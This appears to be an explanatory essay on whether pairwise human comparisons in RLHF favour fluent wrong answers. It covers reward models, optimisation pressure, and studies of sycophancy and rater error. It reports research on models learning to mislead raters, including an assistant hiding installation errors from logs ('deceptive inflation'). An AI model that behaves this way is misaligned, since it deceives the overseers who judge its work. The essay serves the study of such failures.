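# Do pairwise human comparisons reward fluent wrong answers over clumsy correct ones?

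## How a comparison between two answers becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Developers then adjust it using judgements of the answers it writes itself, many of which come from people. Usually a rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user of the product, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such picks to learn how to score answers, then trains the model to write answers that score highly. The worry is that people often pick the answer that reads well over the one that is right, and that training on their picks makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

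Suppose the question "Is 1,001 prime?" gets two answers. The first is yes, with the reasons in tidy bullets: 1,001 is odd, its digits sum to 2, and it does not end in 0 or 5. The entire second answer is "no its 7 x 143".

The clumsy answer is right, but every bullet in the fluent one is also true. The bullets rule out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, and a reader who half remembers the school tests for divisibility may take that for a proof that 1,001 is prime. A proof would have to try every prime up to 31, and the next one, 7, divides 1,001. The fluent answer looks more careful but is slower to check, because the rater has to notice that a test is missing, whereas checking the clumsy answer takes one multiplication.

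Suppose the rater picks the bullets anyway. The record that enters the training set, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the two answers and a label for the winner, but not the rater's reason. The rater may have followed the divisibility tests and thought them sufficient. Or the rater may have done no arithmetic and liked the layout, found "no its" curt, or wanted some explanation when only one answer offered any. The label is the same in every case. Picking 7 × 143 wouldn't prove that the rater did the multiplication either, since some people just like short answers.

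Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or a loss before training. A slight preference for an answer's bullet points then counts as much as a firm judgement that the other answer is false.

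Developers collect comparisons, even though each one carries little information, partly because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good answer can often recognize one. Another reason is that many requests have no right answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when correctness cannot decide between answers, as with two poems about a goldfish. Many real prompts have a right answer but also better and worse ways of putting it. When a rater compares two explanations of why 1,001 is not prime, a single label covers both correctness and wording.

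### From choices to a score

A reward model is a model, usually itself a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it to preference pairs on the assumption that the numbers explain the choices in a particular way, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), the log-odds that a rater chooses answer A over answer B equal A's score minus B's. The chance of choosing A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every answer's score would change no prediction. Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

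If seven in ten raters prefer the wrong, bulleted answer about 1,001, the scores that best fit their choices put it ahead of the correct one by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model is working as designed, because it is trained to predict raters' choices and its formula has no term for correctness.

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it relies on whatever features went with winning in its training pairs. Those pairs record which answer won but not why. Careful writers tend to format their answers well, so answers with bullets could win more often than not even if the raters checked every claim and ignored the layout. A reward model trained on those pairs may then score answers higher for having bullets, even though no rater did.

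*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that generative reward models, which write a rationale before giving a verdict, can pick the right answer for unsound reasons. In one example, a person has frozen during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one but gives the kind reply's bulleted list as the reason. The paper compares two such models with almost identical accuracy on a public benchmark of human preferences, 74.7% and 74.1%. One gave unsound rationales for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, and the other for 40.0%. When each was used to train the same small language model, performance collapsed with the judge that gave more unsound rationales and kept improving with the other. The comparison covers only two judges, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both supplied the reference reasons and graded the rationales against them. A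 written rationale may also differ from what produced the verdict. Still, the result shows that a judge's accuracy can reveal little about how it will affect a model in training.

### From a score to a policy

The language model in training is the policy: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. In the standard pipeline, developers update the policy so that its answers score higher with the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The quantity to maximize is

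average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. The penalty is there because the reward model is a reliable guide only to answers resembling those that raters compared. Far from them, a high score may mean very little.

β makes a great deal of difference. At the optimum of this objective, the policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Say the starting model wrote the two answers about 1,001 equally often, and the bullets lead by 0.85. With β at 1, the policy would favour the bullets over the clumsy answer by 7 to 3, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the ratio would be about 4,800 to 1. Training runs generally stop short of that optimum, and whether a lean among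 raters grows in this way also depends on what else goes with a high score.

Best-of-N uses the same score without any training. The system draws N answers from a model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If the model produces the fluent wrong answer once in sixteen tries on average, and the reward model scores it above all the others, best-of-16 returns it about 64% of the time.

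Direct preference optimization does not use a separate reward model. *VRM* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning the policy directly on the pairs to make preferred answers more probable. The method scores each answer by how much the policy's probability of producing it has changed since training began, β × log(policy / starting model), and puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses the same labels as reward-model training, so it also lacks any record of why an answer was preferred.

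In production RLHF, developers repeat this loop, revising the preference data and the reward models as they go, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One reason is that policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model as they grow larger and more capable, as NVIDIA reports of its own policies in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA found that generative reward models helped but left substantial failures, so it built a larger one.

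### Correctness, approval and the proxy for approval

A policy can exploit the reward model in two different ways. It might drift into repetitive junk that scores well but that any rater would immediately reject, or towards answers that score well and also mislead raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by distinguishing three rewards.

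Developers ultimately care about correctness, which the researchers write as R*. In the 1,001 example, R* is 1 for the clumsy answer and 0 for the fluent one, whatever anybody thinks of them. In the experiments, R* comes from gold labels, which are records of the right answer that do not depend on the raters under study. These labels come from unit tests for programs and, for questions about a text, from the verdicts of several readers who had no time limit.

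Human approval, R^human, is what one person with limited time says about an answer. The third reward, R^train, is an automatic substitute for that approval, typically a reward model. Training uses it because asking a person about every draft would cost far too much.

Training directly optimizes only the score from the reward model, which stands in for the human raters. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that the reward model has learned some of the raters' weaknesses, so that answers exploiting it also win more approval from people while correctness stays roughly the same. They then reported this pattern in their own training runs. This outcome requires more than ordinary reward hacking, because the answers that fool the reward model must also fool people, whose verdicts the policy never receives during training.

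Much of the evidence on this subject comes from people who judged answers one at a time. Wen and colleagues, for example, showed people a single model output and asked whether it was correct. A preference pair shows two answers side by side, which could make a large difference. A rater who sees only the bullets has to think of dividing by 7 unaided, while a rater who sees both answers can read the refutation and only has to take it seriously. So results from single answers may overstate how often a wrong answer wins a comparison. They could also understate it, since a tidy answer looks tidier next to a messy one.

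The worry about fluent wrong answers now comes apart into three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Presentation sways raters. At its weakest this says that people prefer bullets when two answers are equally correct, which is harmless enough. The claim that matters is that presentation sometimes outweighs correctness, so that the wrong answer wins. Testing it takes pairs in which somebody other than the rater knows which answer is right.
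- Reward models inherit the lean. They might not, if raters err in different directions and the errors cancel. They might also acquire a lean the raters never had, by the route described above.
- Training on the scores raises persuasiveness more than correctness. This can be true even when correctness rises as well. Testing it takes gold labels and human judges, both before and after training.

A study can establish one of these without establishing the others. For instance, raters could be badly biased in ways that a well-built reward model mostly filters out, and a policy could become more convincing for reasons unrelated to its raters.

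### Human comparisons in the training of 2026

For questions like the one about 1,001, developers can replace human judgments with a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this method uses an automatic check instead of a reward model, giving a right answer a positive score and a wrong one nothing. A few lines of code would give "no its 7 x 143" full marks and the bulleted answer nothing. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way instead of with RLHF. Every prompt in the training set had a programmatic check, and the developers did not want noise from a reward model to dominate the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says that preference tuning is good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness, and that work on reasoning and agents often skips it.

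Human comparisons are still used in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes applying verifiable rewards and RLHF together, with each sample going to a verifier or a reward model according to its type. For chat, NVIDIA trained a specialist "teacher" model mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, and then distilled it into the larger of the two models. That teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. NVIDIA aimed the second stage partly at the kind of chat quality that public voting sites measure.

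Other developers keep the method but rely less on human labels. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, describes replacing the conventional reward model with a generative one that follows written rubrics and needs only a small set of human annotations. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) collects no new human labels. Its RLHF stage takes prompts from a public preference dataset, ignores their labels, and scores the answers with an existing open reward model. The policy then inherits any bias that reward model learned from comparisons the developers never saw.

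The question matters most where no automatic check exists. Advice, explanations and summaries contain many statements that could be false, but they have no equivalent of unit tests.

It is hard to establish what the largest laboratories do at this step. Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the material used after pretraining. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that could refer to labels from people or from AI models. OpenAI is vaguer still, saying that GPT-5.5's training data include information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and a description of how they were collected. In his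 lecture, he adds that outsiders therefore cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

Public research relies on substitutes for the large laboratories' closed data: NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, votes released by the comparison site Arena, older annotation sets from Anthropic, and small models that academics train themselves. Some of these substitutes also train real products. NVIDIA built the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) from HelpSteer3, part of an Arena dataset and some synthetic safety data. But visitors to Arena vote casually and without instructions, whereas annotators for a large laboratory typically work through pages of them. The instructions that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, told annotators how to weigh truthfulness alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. If annotators follow such guidance,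 the closed data should favour fluent errors less than the public data do. Lambert lists whether they follow it, or fall back on their own tastes under time pressure, among the field's open questions.

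## Theory: when a bias in raters becomes a trait of the model

A bias among raters can grow or disappear during training, depending largely on how often the raters catch errors. The following example uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic.

Suppose raters compare a fluent wrong answer with a clumsy correct one. A rater finds the error with probability d and then picks the correct answer. A rater who misses it goes by impression and picks the fluent answer with probability s. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability (1 − d)s. If raters find the error 30% of the time, and 80% of those who miss it prefer the fluent answer, the wrong answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong answer then scores ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 higher than the correct one.

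Suppose the starting policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Let k = 1/β, so that the optimal policy weights each answer by e^(kr) and a larger k means more optimization pressure.

| Chance of finding the error (d) | Wrong answer wins | Score gap | Wrong answers at k = 5 | Wrong answers at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | +0.24 | 46% | 74% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 3% | 0.4% |

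When s is 0.8, the direction in which training pushes the policy flips at d = 0.375, where (1 − d) × 0.8 is exactly one half. Since s can't exceed 1, the wrong answer can't win most comparisons once raters find the error more than half the time. If the raters who miss the error choose at random, so that s is 0.5, any detection at all pushes the policy towards the correct answer. In this model, missing errors does harm only when the raters who miss them also tend to prefer the fluent answer.

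Real prompts differ in how hard their errors are to find. Suppose half have d = 0.5, half have d = 0.3, and the reward model learns the raters' choices on each kind. At k = 10, wrong answers nearly disappear from the easy prompts but make up 74% of answers to the hard ones. The policy's overall error rate therefore rises from 20% to 37%, even though raters pick the correct answer in 52% of comparisons.

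### The general result

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the same mechanism for a policy that can write any number of different answers. Their subject is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, but their theorems about optimization cover any property of an answer. Let g record the property, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At the optimum, training changes the average of g by

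Cov(g, e^(kr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the answers that the starting model gives to the prompt, and Z is the average of e^(kr) over those answers. (The paper writes β for what is k here.) So training makes a property more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, it tends to go with a high value of e^(kr).

For a yes-or-no property the formula becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

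where p is the share of starting answers with the property, m₁ is the average of e^(kr) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. In the worked example at k = 5, with the correct answer's score set to zero, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (3.34 − 1) / 1.47. That is a rise of about 25 points, as in the table. The factor p(1 − p) means that training has little to work on when the model is already sure of itself. A policy that gave the wrong answer 1% of the time would reach only about 3% at the same pressure.

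When k is small, e^(kr) is close to a straight line, so comparing m₁ with m₀ reduces to comparing average scores. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. If wrong answers score higher on average than right ones, a little optimization makes wrong answers more common.

Strong optimization can give a different result, because e^(kr) gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, while 99% of wrong answers score 0 and the remaining 1% are so persuasive that they score 5. Wrong answers then average only 0.05, and weak training at k = 0.5 reduces them from 20% of the policy's output to 14%. At k = 2 they make up 88%, and nearly all of them are the persuasive kind. The effect can also help, as in the paper's own counterexample, where a few high-scoring corrections reverse a drift towards agreement. Someone who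 audits a reward model by comparing the average scores of right and wrong answers could therefore approve one that does damage under stronger optimization.

Best-of-N follows a similar formula, but it depends only on how the scores rank, not on how far apart they are. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selecting the best of N multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). In the worked example with d = 0.3, best-of-16 returns the wrong answer whenever at least one of the sixteen drafts contains it, which happens 97% of the time. That percentage would be the same if raters had preferred the wrong answer by nine to one.

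### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

A reward model learns from raters' choices which of two kinds of answer to prefer, but only some pairs bear directly on that preference. Comparing two wrong answers shows which one raters like better, but not how they weigh wrong answers against right ones. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a bias statistic over mixed pairs, in which one answer has a given property and the other lacks it. The statistic is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the answer with the property. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap between the answers with the property and those without it.

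How often wrong answers win doesn't determine whether the reward model favors them, because its scores reflect log-odds, which give lopsided results more weight. Suppose 90% of wrong answers are plausible and beat the correct answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blunders that win 1% of the time. Wrong answers then win 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for each plausible answer and −4.60 for each blunder, so the bias statistic, which averages them, is −0.09. The reward model therefore scores wrong answers lower on average, even though raters usually prefer them.

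That is reassuring only for very light training, because a negative gap of this sort mostly reflects raters' ability to recognize nonsense. Training soon eliminates the blunders that dragged the average down, and the remaining plausible errors beat the correct answer. If this policy also starts with 20% wrong answers, the share rises to 63% by k = 5 under the covariance formula.

Raters' choices may also not fit any set of scores. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C add up to the log-odds of A beating C, but people's choices need not be that consistent. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the bias statistic is clearly positive (0.32) but the fitted reward gap is slightly negative (−0.07). They also prove that a large enough bias statistic guarantees a positive gap. The threshold is 0.22 if all the choice probabilities on mixed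 pairs, true and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's probabilities differ from the true ones by two percentage points on average. The 0.24 in the worked example would be just above this threshold.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters would favour agreement over correction. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, which fits the finding of Sharma and colleagues (2024) that people tend to choose answers matching the user's beliefs, other qualities being equal. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. From this second reason they conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when a product collects votes from its users. The conjecture would also matter for fluent errors, since someone who has to ask whether 1,001 is prime is less likely to notice a wrong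 answer.

### A test on agreement with users

To test whether reward models are biased this way, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while claiming to be unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. When a user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed yes, one answer agreed and explained how the body "converts" the tissue, while another said that it cannot happen.

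Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. Corrective answers scored higher on average on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher under the "Are you sure?" challenge.

The second experiment tested whether this tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N on a different language model that had not yet been through RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. The same language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

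The best-of-N result is partly built in, because the reward model that sorted the prompts also picked the winners. It does show that a tilt measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The 30–40% figure is less reliable. Shapira and colleagues point out that the two instructions produce different styles as well as different verdicts, and that they did not control for length or emphasis, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. Some prompts also lack a clear falsehood, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. No raters took part, so the experiments provide evidence only about how reward affects behaviour, and the claim that raters' bias affects reward rests on the mathematics.

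Applying any of this to fluent errors is an inference. The algebra still holds, since g can mark a fluent wrong answer as easily as one that agrees with the user. But the data don't show how often a reward model scores a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one on ordinary prompts, where the user isn't mistaken.

The paper also derives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement on a prompt is

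λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / k

or zero if that is negative. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one this penalty produces stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Shapira and colleagues left it as theory and did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a related agreement signal under best-of-N and did reduce sycophancy.

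A penalty of this kind requires a detector that recognizes agreement and someone who knows that the belief is false. Penalizing fluent errors would similarly require a detector of wrong answers, but a developer who had one could reward correctness directly and would hardly need the penalty. Developers could penalize fluency itself, but that would also penalize every correct answer that is fluent.

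### Raters who see only part of what happened

The worked example takes d as given. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine one reason it could be low, which is that the rater doesn't see everything the model did. For example, a coding assistant may run dozens of commands and show the user only a short log. They assume that the rater infers from each log what probably happened, estimates how good that would be, and then chooses between two logs as in the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that RLHF on such choices, even with unlimited data, rewards the policy for how good its behaviour looks to the rater. The result extends to direct preference optimization.

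The gap between looks and value has two parts. Raters overestimate some behaviour and underestimate other behaviour, so that on average

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has higher apparent value and lower true value than the policy that is best. By the equation, it must either raise overestimation or lower underestimation. Lang and colleagues call raising overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call lowering underestimation "overjustification", meaning that the policy sacrifices something of real value to make its good work visible.

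Their two examples concern software installation. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A rater who sees no error may conclude that the assistant never attempted the installation, which is better than failing at it. If the rater is not suspicious enough, the optimal policy hides its errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so the rater may suspect that the assistant skipped it. A policy trained on this rater's choices turns on long, detailed logging, which the rater dislikes but still prefers to having no evidence of the installation.

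Padding can thus be a response to suspicious raters, which complicates the advice to make raters more sceptical. By analogy, padding in written answers would be paragraphs of reasons and reassurances meant to persuade a rater who can't check the conclusion. But Lang and colleagues tested their theory only on these miniature tasks, with a simulated rater. The policy switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the formula predicted, but in the logging example it departed from the prediction in four cases.

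Developers could try to correct for what raters cannot see if they knew what raters believe about it. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the policy still hid errors. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so comparing more logs cannot show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

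The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly. They would then discount a clean log by the right amount, so apparent and true value would match. Similarly, raters who knew that a model's tidy answers were wrong half the time could stop trusting tidiness. Lang and colleagues call such perfect knowledge and reasoning unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so what raters have learned about it may no longer hold.

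The problem is worse for an idealized learner. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that behaves optimally however its circumstances change. If its evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would judge true instead of its own honest best guess. Removing the mistakes does not fully solve the problem. If raters judge only whether small numbers are prime, and do so without error, their feedback fits "give the right answer" and "give the answer these raters would accept" equally well. The two policies differ only on harder cases, such as 1,001, that the raters might misjudge. Friedl and colleagues prove that training that favors neither of two such policies may produce the second. They do not estimate how likely this is, and no real model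 is optimal under every change of circumstances. Their result also applies to feedback of any kind, so switching from comparisons to single ratings would not avoid the problem.

### Errors that raters share

Developers who worry about careless raters commonly give the same pair to several people and check whether they agree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that annotation projects usually try to maximize agreement, but that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when people are recording preferences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers left agreement statistics out of their descriptions of methods.

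Agreement between raters is a poor test for fluent errors. In the worked example, suppose s is 0.95, so that 95% of raters who miss the error prefer the fluent answer. If nobody finds the error, two raters agree about 90% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. If half of them find it, they agree only 50% of the time. A developer who discards pairs on which raters disagree would therefore discard errors that some raters caught more often than errors that nobody caught.

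Collecting more labels does not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for a different bias. They suspect that raters under strain, for instance after hours of disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and the strain raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the chance across the whole dataset rises by fδ. More labels from the same workforce only make the estimate of this shifted chance more precise.

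The bias survives even when every rater judges independently, because the raters err in the same direction. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes a large workforce less informative than the same number of independent raters. In one of the paper's illustrations, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

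If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. That is a score gap of 0.12, which multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3 when k is 10. These values are again illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the bias they describe as a hypothesis, and say that most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, with little directly from people who rank answers. But the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, including one towards bullet points.

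Reward models are usually checked by how accurately they predict raters' choices. This check cannot expose a bias that the raters share, because a model that reproduces the bias scores well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that the check is insensitive even to random errors, which he introduced by reversing some of the labels in a public preference dataset. Training on data with 10% of the labels reversed lowered one small reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would notice. When Wu reversed half the labels, which leaves no information in them, best-of-N selection with the resulting model brought no improvement, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with N.

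The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with pure noise. Evidently, the scores of a reward model that has learned nothing about quality can still depend partly on length. Wu flipped labels at random and used another reward model as his standard, so the experiment does not measure how raters' shared errors affect correctness. It does suggest that a presentation feature can gain influence because the labels are poor, even if no rater favoured it.

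### The missing numbers

The theory can predict the direction of the effect from the raters' choice probabilities, but predicting its size also requires the starting model's error rate on each kind of prompt, the scores at the very top of the range, and the amount of pressure that training applies. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training runs meet neither condition, and their reward models may misjudge answers in ways that no rater would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and that the size of the effect they describe is unknown in working systems.

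The result is so sensitive to these quantities that rough guesses aren't enough. In the worked example at k = 10, the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 36% if raters find 35% of errors, but falls to 10% if they find 40%.

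## Experiments that change an answer's style and watch the raters

In the worked example, the direction of training depends on how often raters find an error and how often those who miss it pick the fluent answer. Ordinary votes don't reveal either rate, because well-presented answers are often also better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site for comparing models, concludes that separating a preference for formatting from a preference for quality requires an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

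### Two versions of the same answer

Suppose a rater sees two answers that make the same claims, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and bullets. They are equally correct, so any preference is for the presentation. That preference is also a fair guide to how raters choose when one answer is wrong and they haven't noticed the error.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test with 30 pairs of answers that differed in markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. Two annotators chose the markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. With so few verdicts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, so the annotators may have had no preference or a fairly strong one. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the annotators.

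Taken at face value, the 57% figure would make fluent errors much less dangerous than the 80% assumed in the worked example. The wrong answer would lose most comparisons if raters found more than 12% of errors, compared with 37.5% in the worked example.

Changing other features had similarly modest effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts written by people with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, mostly for clarity and excitement. They disagreed about which versions were more trustworthy. Some clearly favoured the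 human originals and others the rewrites, and for many texts they had no clear preference.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found a clearer preference. Disabled participants compared two sets of notes on short stories, one written by trained members of the disability community and the other by GPT-4o. The notes pointed out language that demeans disabled people, explained the problem and suggested a correction. Participants agreed with both sets equally but significantly preferred the AI's, citing its consistency and accessible style. The two sets also differed in substance, and participants valued the emotional depth of the human notes, so style may not account for the whole preference.

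Holding content fixed is also hard, because researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how such rewriting distorts the certainty of scientific claims, partly by asking people which of two versions sounds more confident. A model told only to tidy a paragraph might turn "may cause" into "causes". Raters comparing the two versions would then be judging different claims as well as different styles.

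### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early, two-part controlled study of how raters respond to errors.

In the first part, four language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Together with reference texts from the source datasets, this gave 900 outputs. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error:

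- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the prompt
- self-contradiction

Both groups saw two outputs at a time but judged each separately, so nobody had to choose a winner. The error-markers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60p a pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically took less than three minutes to check both outputs for everything on the list.

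Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted an output's overall score from its marked errors. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, though each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs.

The regression can't show that people care little about factual errors. It relied on the errors that crowdworkers marked, and the second part of the study suggests that they missed most of the factual ones. Errors they didn't notice couldn't lower their scores. Refusals are obvious, and agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

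The researchers also mixed in some answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these down for relevance, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression of an answer and let it influence every other judgement.

The second part of the study varied the style. Hidden instructions told five models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two other instructions asked for complex language, or for words simple enough for a child. This gave 1,500 outputs, including some produced without any such instruction. The researchers themselves marked errors in a subset of 300, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual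 errors in these shares of outputs:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer errors while the researchers marked more. Crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the flawed outputs when the tone was cautious, 21% when ordinary and 9% when assertive. These upper limits assume that every output they marked really was wrong. Individual raters may have done better, because an output counted as wrong only if most of its four annotators marked it, with a tie counting as half. Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked about as many errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

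A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each output was. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. But for assertiveness, the crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. Good answers are usually persuasive, so this wording probably accounts for some of the 0.68.

### When the content changes with the tone

The hidden instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as their style. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. When asked how to make sloe gin under that instruction, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and gave instructions for ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, the same model gave a recipe for sloe gin, which anyone who wanted sloe gin would prefer regardless of tone.

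Leaving out the refusals helps only partly, because the remaining cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to state fewer facts. The correlation between assertiveness and quality is therefore weak evidence about tone alone. The result on missed errors is stronger evidence. The researchers marked fewer errors in the cautious outputs, and if content were the whole explanation, crowdworkers should have done the same, but they marked more. However, they may have marked some errors that weren't there because they generally disliked timid answers. In that case, 57% overstates how well they spotted real errors.

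Another weakness is that the researchers marked the errors themselves. They knew what they were testing, and an output's tone would often have revealed which instruction produced it. The reported percentages match 14 flawed outputs out of 57 for the assertive instruction and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one. With samples that small, it's uncertain whether assertive outputs contained more errors.

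Hosking and colleagues also compared models. At a given quality score, raters found Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, the most assertive. They found Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF, the least assertive. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in size, data and developer. The results for Command do show that an answer can score well without sounding very assertive.

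All these models date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the catch rates above may not apply.

### Fluent errors against clumsy correct answers

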